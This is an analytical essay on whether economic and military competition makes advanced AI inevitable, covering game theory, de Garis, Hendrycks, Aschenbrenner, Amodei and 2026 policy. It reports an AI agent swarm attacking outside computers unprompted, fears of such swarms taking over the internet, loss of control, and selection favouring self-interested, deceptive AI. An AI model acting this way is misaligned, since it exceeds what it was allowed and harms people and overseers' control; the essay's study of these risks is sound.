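# Economic and Military Pressure to Build Advanced AI Despite Known Risks

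## The argument and its premises

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Some of the people leading that effort also warn that it could end in catastrophe. Writers on AI have long explained this by arguing that advanced AI promises so much money and military strength that somebody will build it however dangerous it looks, and that a company or country that holds back only gives those gains to a rival. If they are right, warnings and good intentions change very little. Otherwise, the builders are making a choice and could make a different one.

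### The risks that builders acknowledge

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Losing control means that a system pursues something nobody asked for and people cannot readily stop it. His example is an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked outside computers without being told to. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), warns that a dictator or a company could use AI to seize power. Sam Altman,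 the head of OpenAI, also told the UN Security Council in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI," according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

Neither man claims that catastrophe is certain, and Amodei wrote in January that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. There is also some reason to discount what they say. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But people who publicly describe a technology as a possible threat to humanity still go on building it, which is puzzling even if their warnings are wrong or not wholly sincere.

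### Four premises

The usual explanation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Whoever builds advanced AI gains greatly in wealth or military power.
2. Much of the risk falls on other people.
3. No authority can bind all the builders.
4. No builder can be sure that the others are holding back.

Therefore someone builds it.

Amodei makes nearly all of this argument in one paragraph of his January essay. He writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He cannot see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the economic and military value at stake and the lack of any real means of enforcement. He leaves out of that paragraph the premise about who bears the risk.

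The claim about wealth and power is the oldest part of the argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) set out the economic side in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a machine at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. A firm replaces a worker when a machine does the job about as well for less. A narrow system, good at one task, needs major changes or a complete redesign before it can take on another, whereas a general one would learn it. As narrow systems take over routine tasks, the remaining work demands flexibility, so the reward for building a general system grows. On the military side, they note that the owners of such machines could use them to develop weapons and to plan operations or political takeovers.

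Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, add that a system with more freedom over how to reach a goal can search a wider range of solutions, and may find one that no person would have thought of. They also point to curiosity and prestige, motives that have little to do with money or armies. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he also believed that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. The premise therefore probably understates how motivated people are to build advanced AI.

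Economists call the kind of harm in the second premise an externality, because it falls on people other than those who decide. A household that burns its garden rubbish gets a tidy garden while the neighbours get most of the smoke, so it lights more fires than the street as a whole would choose. Similarly, an AI developer collects the revenue from its model, but if a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen, the people who fall ill could be anywhere. The comparison is imperfect because a disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too, but even then a developer bears only one person's share of the loss and stands to gain far more than one person's share of the profit. For this sort of reason, Chan and colleagues expected companies to deploy riskier systems to suit the industry rather than the people most likely to be harmed.

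An externality is ordinarily corrected by an authority that can tax it, forbid it or make whoever causes it pay. Such an authority exists within a country, where Karpf argues that regulation changes what markets reward, but not across borders. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). At the Security Council the next day, the United States opposed a global regulatory body, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported. This is good evidence that no authority binds all the builders today. But the premise is that no such authority *can* exist, and one president's policy at one time doesn't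 settle that.

There is unusually direct testimony to the builders' doubts about each other. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories describe every company, and every country, as under "intense competitive pressure" (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

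Verification would relieve the doubt by letting the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In athletics, for example, drug testing lets a runner who would rather compete clean do so without fearing a disadvantage, because she knows her rivals are tested too. Amodei's September proposal would similarly place outside evaluators inside each AI company with roughly the access of an employee, as is sometimes done with supervisors in banks. That might reassure one company about another, but it is much harder to say whether anything similar could work between governments.

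Between states, the doubt also takes the form of a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive preparations make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Something similar happens when a family buys a heavier car to be safer in a crash. This makes a crash more dangerous for people in lighter cars, and some of them then buy heavier cars too, though nobody wishes anyone harm. In the military version that Chan and colleagues describe, one country's forces adopt a system that acts faster than human decision-makers, which may upset a balance of power and push other countries to follow, with less care than any of them would have taken alone.

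### Two games that look alike

Does the conclusion follow? That depends on what the builders want, and two simple games from game theory separate the possibilities.

Two grocers on the same street are deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay shut, customers shop on Saturday instead and both grocers get a day off. If only one opens, it takes some of the other's trade. If each grocer cares about trade above all, each does better by opening, either to win customers from a closed rival or to avoid losing them to an open one. Both end up working Sundays for much the same weekly takings, though both would have preferred that neither opened. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

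Now suppose that both grocers value a free Sunday more than the extra trade. Each will stay shut as long as the other does, and opens only for fear of losing customers to the other. This is an assurance game, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same, and defects if it does not.

An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma can both end with the two grocers' shops open on Sunday, but the remedies differ. In an assurance game, the grocers need only a reliable way to see whether the other shop is shut. In a prisoner's dilemma, this doesn't help, because a grocer who knows the rival is shut still gains by opening. Those grocers need someone who can fine them for opening, or at least a reason to fear that the rival will open the next week in return.

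The importance of each of the four premises also depends on which game AI developers are in. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, they keep building mostly because there is no authority over them, and their distrust of one another hardly matters. If it is an assurance game, they keep building almost entirely because of that distrust, and verification might be enough without a world regulator.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer slowing together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game just as well. Which game it is depends on what a lab would do if it knew that all the others had slowed, and neither the article nor the employees' statement settles that. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*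 (2025) uses a broader term, "collective action problem", for any case in which all would gain from cooperating but each believes it is better off defecting. This is perhaps the safer label until someone has worked out the payoffs. The paper also quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A company that meant this would be playing an assurance game, at least with rivals it trusted.

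The conclusion is only that *someone* will build advanced AI, so one firm or country declining does not refute it. The more firms and countries are able to build it, the more would have to decline. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that advanced AI can be built at a price somebody can pay. In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy could still cite distinguished scientists who thought AGI was remote, but leading developers now talk about it arriving within a few years.

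### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call advanced AI inevitable can mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

In the strict sense, calling advanced AI inevitable means that no one has a choice about whether it is built. Amodei came close to this in January when he wrote that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". Karpf disagrees: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Chan and colleagues discuss the same objection under the name of techno-determinism, citing critics who argue that calling AI inevitable excuses developers from responsibility and removes the reason to regulate them. Chan and colleagues grant the danger, but reply that a person can campaign to ban some systems while also working to limit the harm in case the campaign fails.

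In the predictive sense, a choice exists, but its outcome is predictable. For example, a grocer is free to close on Sunday, but very few do when a rival across the road is open. The four premises can support this sense but no stronger one, because they describe incentives, which work only through people's choices. This is also the sense that can be tested, by looking at how firms and governments have behaved under similar pressure.

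In the eventual sense, "inevitable" means that advanced AI will arrive at some point, but people can hasten or delay it. Every patient's death is inevitable in this sense, and people still think doctors' work is worthwhile. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Amodei's own essays show why it helps to keep the meanings apart. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed only for a slight moderation. By September he was writing that the industry must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had run their attack. Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, repeated that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible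 and undesirable". Within a year he had changed his mind about the timing of advanced AI but not about whether it would arrive. This change is a reason not to treat a confident judgement of what is untenable as a fixed fact, but it is not yet evidence that the industry will slow down.

### Three views

The inevitability view is that economic and military pressure makes advanced AI close to certain, whatever the risks. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis gave early versions of this view. People who hold it do not dispute any of the four premises, and their argument requires the predictive sense of "inevitable".

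The racing view is that rivals will build advanced AI anyway, so one's own side should build it first. Trump took this view at the General Assembly: "We're leading now over China by a lot," he said, and he meant to keep it that way. Those who hold this view generally accept that no authority can bind the builders and that the builders can't trust one another. They dispute the premise about risk. They think the danger depends on who builds the technology and how carefully, and that the side that loses the race may bear the worst of it.

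The restraint view is that the race is a choice and that slowing or stopping it is feasible. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Proponents of this view mainly dispute the premises about authority and trust, arguing that governments that want common rules and inspections can set them up. They can also question the prize, since a builder that loses control of its own system does not gain it.

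Many people hold parts of more than one view. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In January, he had tried to reconcile these aims by arguing that denying advanced chips to authoritarian states would give democracies a lead of a few years, and that they could use part of that time to proceed carefully.

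## The case that pressure makes advanced AI close to inevitable

In *Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He used the term for the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than our own and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He allowed that this might never happen, perhaps because machines cannot think or because the brain is so much more powerful than any computer that engineers will never catch up. But he argued that each advance in automation brings so great an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

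This argument is stronger than it looks because it doesn't require anyone to want a superhuman machine. A factory owner wants a cheaper production line, an air force wants a faster radar, and each improvement is worth making on its own. A government that wanted to halt the process would have to choose an improvement to forbid. Forbidding an early one would immediately deprive its citizens of something useful because of a distant danger, but if it waited for a late one, its rivals would need little more progress to build the machine themselves.

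Vinge went further and claimed that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". This is much harder to defend. He gives good reason to think that a ban by one country would be futile, since others could go ahead and gain the advantage, but hardly any reason to think the same of a ban by all countries. If all governments were that frightened, each would prefer that nobody built advanced AI. That would put them in an assurance game, in which each is willing to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. They might still fail to stop development because they doubted each other or because a private group went ahead in secret, but Vinge doesn't argue for either possibility.

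He thought people could still affect how the Singularity begins, and so how badly it turns out. "We are the initiators," he wrote, comparing it to an avalanche, which something small sets off. But he admitted that it may not be clear which way to push.

### How an industry becomes hard to stop

Vinge says little about how the pressure would build up. Hugo de Garis, who in 2001 was leading an attempt to build an artificial brain at Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, described it step by step. He was writing about machines far beyond advanced AI, with capacities trillions of trillions of times greater than a person's, which he called artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He did not expect to live to see one. His argument covers the whole development of such machines, with advanced AI as an early stage.

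De Garis (2001) argued in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that the rise of the artilect "will probably be inevitable" because the economic and military pressures to build it will be enormous. He supported this with a forecast of hundreds of trillions of dollars a year in spending on what he called brain-based computing, meaning computers and robots modeled on the brain. He made the argument more fully in a book manuscript, *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001).

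The economic argument begins with products that people like. Many people live alone, so a computer that can hold a conversation will sell very well, and it will sell better as it learns its owner's interests and gets to know its owner as a spouse would. Household robots will start with vacuuming and take on more chores each year. Teaching machines will adapt to each pupil, whereas a schoolteacher has to aim at the middle of the class. Owners will then replace last year's machine with a smarter one, as they did with personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

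Next, people come to depend on the industry for a living. De Garis expected millions of them to design and make these machines, which would be as central to the economy as cars and oil were in the twentieth century. Company leaders would have devoted their careers to the project and have a lot of money at stake. Politicians would know that a halt could damage the whole economy. So by the time the machines are clever enough to frighten the public, a large part of society would have reasons to keep going. De Garis predicted that the owners would respond to this fear by making their products "warm and fuzzy" and not talking too vividly about how intelligent later models might become.

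A town that depends on one mine is in a similar position. If the mine turns out to poison the river, closing it would also close the shops, and most of the people who would have to vote for closure are miners and shopkeepers. This plausibly explains why an industry gets harder to halt over time. But towns do sometimes close their mines, and de Garis conceded that public pressure might slow or even stop the development of artilects in the commercial sector.

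Demand for clean floors and patient tutors explains why firms build useful machines, but a household has no obvious need for one that is trillions of times cleverer than its owner. De Garis raised the possibility of a legal ceiling on robot intelligence, high enough for usefulness and too low for danger. The replacement cycle partly explains why development might continue anyway, since each model is a little better than the last and there is no obvious place to stop. Someone would therefore have to impose a ceiling against the wishes of buyers and sellers, but this does not show that the ceiling would fail.

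In 2001, he thought it was premature to stop research because the machines would be so useful for the next 30 or 40 years, and he wanted humanity to decide once they threatened to overtake us. If he was right about economic momentum, following his advice would make the problem worse by delaying the decision until it is hardest to make.

### Armies that cannot stop first

De Garis thought the military pressure was stronger still. There is no world state, so each country has to defend itself. He expected the United States and China to become the main rivals, which they have, and he argued that neither defence ministry could risk letting the other build more intelligent soldier robots or better computers for planning a war. Each would fear that the other would continue if it stopped. He cited the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in 1957 as a precedent. The shock led the American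 government to set up the research agency now known as DARPA, and the US military went on to pay for a large share of American research on AI.

De Garis expected governments to respond to public protest against military research by making the research secret rather than slowing it down, since governments tend to become undemocratic when national security is at stake. Civilian researchers who came under attack for their work could move to weapons laboratories, where the state would protect them.

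Conscience would not help much either. Alarmed researchers may resign, but that leaves a less worried staff. If 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers are worried and 30 of them leave, the worried share drops from 40% to about 14%, and fewer people remain to object to the next step. De Garis imagined laboratories then screening recruits for enthusiasm. A worried researcher who stayed and tried sabotage would do temporary damage, stand trial for treason and be replaced.

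This mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to artilects, and it could apply to any company whose cautious employees leave. However, it assumes that the company can do without them. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, doubts that this is true of AI today. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that very few people meaningfully advance the field, and gives the example of a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta. If people like this researcher refused, a laboratory would become slower as well as less cautious. But the example also counts against his argument, because the researcher reportedly accepted after Meta added another half a billion.

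On de Garis's own forecasts, the military pressure to build artilects could be gone before anyone is able to build one. He expected the rivalry between the United States and China to last another 20 to 50 years, after which he was sure that China would be a democracy. In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he judged that a global government was likely to exist by the middle of the century. He also expected artilects to take longer than the 30 or 40 years he had left to live. This is more of a problem for de Garis than for the inevitability view, because someone who expects advanced AI within a few years and no world government by 2050 can still accept his military argument.

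### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis expected belief, as well as economic and military pressure, to drive the building of artilects. He predicted that humanity would divide into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who want to prevent it. Cosmists see building artilects as the destiny of the species and something close to a religion, and they would consider refusing a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Terrans reply that nobody can predict how such complex machines would treat people, so the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build one. De Garis described himself as a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. He continued to build artificial brains while warning that work like his could lead to billions of deaths.

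Those deaths would come from a war between the two camps late in this century. Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk everyone's lives, and Cosmists would expect the attack and arm themselves. He got his figure of billions by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is a poor forecasting method.

The war matters here because of what it implies about inevitability, but de Garis was not consistent on that question. In his February 2001 essay he wrote that machines would probably become smarter than us this century "if humanity chooses to allow it to happen". Later in the same essay he described the artilect as probably inevitable. In the manuscript he says that the rise of artificial brains seems unstoppable unless a mass political movement blocks it, and that he is writing so that people can choose to stop the Cosmists. By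 2008 he had combined the two positions, saying that building artilects will be inevitable "because we will choose to do it".

The formula is coherent if "inevitable" is meant as a prediction. But the prediction then depends on what people would choose, and de Garis's evidence on this does not support him. At the end of his lectures, he asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. He had expected about one in ten to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did. People who come to hear a brain builder speak are hardly typical, so their votes are weak evidence of what the public would choose. Even taken at face value, the votes are evidence that "we" disagree about whether to build artilects.

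A defender can reply that the Cosmists don't need a majority, because two-fifths of humanity is far more than enough to build the machine, particularly if they work in a secret laboratory. That is a good reply, but it changes the claim. Whether artilects arrive now depends on whether the people who object can stop the people who don't, and de Garis plainly thought they might. In his 2008 scenario the Terrans seize the global government and strike first, and in the manuscript he considers what life would be like "if the Terrans win". He expected a close fight, which is inconsistent with calling the outcome irresistible.

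He finally falls back on the argument that even if the Terrans killed every Cosmist, the vision of the artilect would inspire new ones. That may be true, but it would make the artilect inevitable only at some unspecified time, and the argument no longer depends on economic or military pressure.

### Pressure without ambition

Later writers mostly left out the gods and the war. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that ordinary cost-cutting by firms is enough to drive demand for more general machines, and armies cut costs too. In 2000 the US Congress instructed the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. A report by the US Air Force's chief scientist found that needing fewer people offered the greatest potential savings. Armies would therefore have a reason to automate even without a rival.

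Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a kind of dependence that de Garis missed. People hand over more and more decisions to machines, until the machines become very difficult to replace even if they stop following instructions. De Garis considered only the difficulty of stopping an industry from which people earn their living. Sotala and Yampolskiy still count regulation among the most promising medium-term responses. Firms guided by costs will also respond when a government changes those costs.

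Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers produce many versions and base new systems on old ones, and customers adopt whichever versions perform best.

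Suppose one company's purchasing system asks a manager to approve every order and a rival's system does not. The rival's system is faster, so more firms buy it, and the following year other developers copy it. After enough rounds, most systems in use act with very little supervision, though none of the buyers intended this. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that gain influence and look after their own interests. Vinge already thought in 1993 that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would also make it less able than a mind without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

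The best reply is that selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and people have a good deal of control over the environment of AI systems. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile for thousands of years because a dangerous bull is a nuisance to its owner. If courts held firms liable for what their unsupervised systems bought, a system that asked for approval before buying might well outsell one that didn't. Hendrycks would not object to this, since he proposes constraints on AI systems and institutions that encourage cooperation. His argument also starts from a point where people are already building and selling capable AI. It therefore gives much stronger reasons to expect careless systems to crowd out careful ones than to think that nobody could have stopped the process earlier.

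### Inventions waiting to be found

The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. The conjecture does not mention profit or war. The idea is that someone who searches a house for long enough will find everything in it, whatever order they search the rooms in.

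The conjecture is a weak case for the inevitability of advanced AI because it applies only if scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. People who want to stop advanced AI want some of those efforts to cease, and the conjecture does not address whether they will. One could answer that the condition concerns science as a whole, so a ban on one branch would only cause delay while progress elsewhere made the forbidden step easier. That may well be right, but the delay could be ten years or a thousand. In *The Future of Humanity*, one of the works in which he put the conjecture forward, Bostrom also observes that human organisation has grown in scale, creating new opportunities for coordination.

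The boldest recent version of the argument again includes profit and war. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that, at least to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed." The three founded Mechanize, a startup that makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI, and whose stated aim is to enable "the full automation of the economy" (launch announcement, reproduced in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but can't keep from reaching the bottom.

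Their first piece of evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Their second piece of evidence is that societies with no contact arrive at similar solutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials in societies that had developed separately from theirs for more than 10,000 years.

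These examples are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. We would still have telephones if Bell had never worked on them. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone, so we can't learn from it what happens when people do try to prevent a technology.

Barnett and colleagues point to three failed attempts to suppress a technology: Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case, though, the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to stop it from spreading. Copying a working machine is usually much easier than building the first one, and copying software is easier still. These failures are therefore good evidence that advanced AI would be difficult to contain once built, but weaker evidence that somebody will build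 it.

They also address what seem to be the two strongest counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say Americans turned away from nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams did the same job at about the same cost. They accept human cloning as an exception so far, but note that a clone would take decades to provide an advantage and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that people can forgo a technology if it has good substitutes or its benefits come slowly, but not if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

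They argue that advanced AI is of the second kind. Even with better vacuums, you still need one cleaner for each room, but once you can build a robot that cleans a room unaided, you can make a thousand of them and need no cleaners. The same reasoning applies to almost every job, so a country that declined to automate would soon fall far behind the rest.

Drago answers this essay point by point. He notes that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, so a society can have a useful invention and not put it to practical use. This refutes the claim that everyone develops the same technologies in the same order. It is weaker evidence against the claim about competition, since Drago agrees that the lack of wheels probably held those societies back.

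His example of renewable energy is better. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal for a long time, and became competitive because governments and investors funded them anyway. Barnett and colleagues take the existence of a substitute as given, but in this case people created one on purpose. Drago hopes for something similar in AI, with systems that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. It is uncertain whether such systems could keep up with full automation, and the example of the thousand cleaning robots is a serious reason for doubt.

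Drago also calls the position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people pursued must have offered a decisive advantage and any they left alone must not have. This is a little unfair in the case of cloning, since a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, which is an independent reason to expect a slow return. But he is right that the claim has narrowed from a law about all technology to a rule about technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. That rule can be tested only if someone says which technologies those are before seeing whether people pursue them.

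The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Drago finds this telling, because people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. Barnett and colleagues' answer is that the real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about. They concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible. This concession matters little to them, because they think full automation will be wonderful and want it soon, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the danger depends on how much time there is to prepare.

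## The case for racing because rivals will not stop

The case for racing assumes that a rival could stop trying to build advanced AI but won't. A government can accept this without believing that advanced AI is inevitable. If that is right, a country that holds back affects only who builds advanced AI first, not whether anyone builds it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view but illustrate it with a set of payoffs for two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

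But the case for racing can hold in an assurance game too. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because a lone racer still risks a disaster. Each country would then hold back if it were sure the other would too. But a country that put the chance of its rival racing above one in five would still do better by racing, provided that its own choice had no effect on the rival's. The numbers are made up, but when being left behind is so much worse than any other result, a little distrust can be enough to make racing the better choice.

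These payoffs depend on several assumptions. Being left behind is only that bad if advanced AI gives its owner a decisive advantage. The argument also assumes that the rival is already racing or likely to start. Winning is worth little unless the winner can control what it builds. Anyone who thinks winning would also be good for the world has to think the winner's values are better than the rival's.

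### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended all of these claims in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. This gave him a financial interest in people believing that AGI was near.

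He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists, each much smarter than the best humans, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, which he estimated at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

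Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would overcome these weapons too, with swarms of tiny drones to sabotage an enemy's missiles and better defences to shoot down the rest. The Gulf War is no evidence for this much stronger claim. An attacker would need to be almost certain of stopping every warhead. If it destroyed 98% of an arsenal of 500, the remaining ten could destroy several of its cities.

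Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He did not claim that it was already racing hard in 2024, and he thought its best models were comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. But China could probably build larger data centres, because it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could also steal the American laboratories' methods, because the laboratories were so poorly guarded.

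Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a system in which people can find and correct their mistakes. A dictator with millions of obedient robot police would never have to fear a coup or an uprising, and his mistakes could become permanent. This is a good reason to fear a dictator's victory, but a weaker reason to trust another winner, because Aschenbrenner also warns that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. He relies on the American constitution to restrain the winner, though it has never had to restrain anyone with that much power.

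The argument can also rest on self-interest alone, without the claim about values, because any country has reason to fear a rival with a decisive advantage. But that version applies to China as much as to the United States.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also argue for a lead on safety grounds, because it gives the leader time to be careful. If the leader's systems start behaving strangely and it wants six months to investigate, it can stop if it is two years ahead. If it is only two months ahead, stopping means losing to the rival, so it will probably carry on and hope for the best.

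He dismissed the alternative of a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would see how much it could gain by winning. Cheating would also be too tempting, because if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a single secret project could win outright. A few hundred secret nuclear warheads, by contrast, change little when two countries already have thousands each. He wanted the United States to wait until it was clearly going to win before offering China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits in exchange for common safety rules.

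This plan needs a long lead, and the United States may not have one. VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược* reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The gap in unreleased models or computing power could be larger than the gap in test scores. But if the lead is only months, Aschenbrenner's own reasoning implies that the leader will have no room for caution.

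The plan also requires that the extra time is long enough to learn how to control the machine. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, argues that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has since weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about this. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, the country with a two-year lead would be the first to lose control.

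### The White House position

In July 2025, the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. The plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

A reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, as Amodei had urged the day before. Trump replied that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the next day he called warnings about AI "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world.

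Aschenbrenner thought the technology could kill enormous numbers of people, and he wanted America to win so that it could be careful. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax, by contrast, would want to build advanced AI even if China did not exist, and needs the rivalry only to answer people who are worried.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the racing view gives a government two priorities: to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow its rivals. American policy in November fits both. In a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation and promised not to let anything stifle "SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that an order he signed in September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Business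 Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that, days before the speech, his government had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. He also threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, "because China will take all of them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

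On 20 November, Donald Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping, China's president, had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he said "Problem is, it may be too super" but did not explain what the guardrails would be. The one specific understanding was that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described it afterwards, but VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Bessent also stressed that it would not stop either country from pursuing a technological advantage, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

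None of this contradicts the racing view, because two governments can agree on some rules and still build AI as fast as they can. An agreement to build more slowly would contradict it, but neither government has announced one.

The administration's domestic measures also do not limit the pace of AI development. In September it signed a voluntary accord with six companies on audits and internal controls (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for independent board committees to meet by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The federal unit that Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy must ensure that America continues to lead the world (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*,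 2026).

### Careful companies at the frontier

AI companies make a similar argument about themselves. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Among companies in the same country, the argument is that if less careful developers will be at the frontier anyway, a careful one should be there too. It can then study the most capable systems, which may be the only way to learn how to make them safe, and governments are more likely to listen to it.

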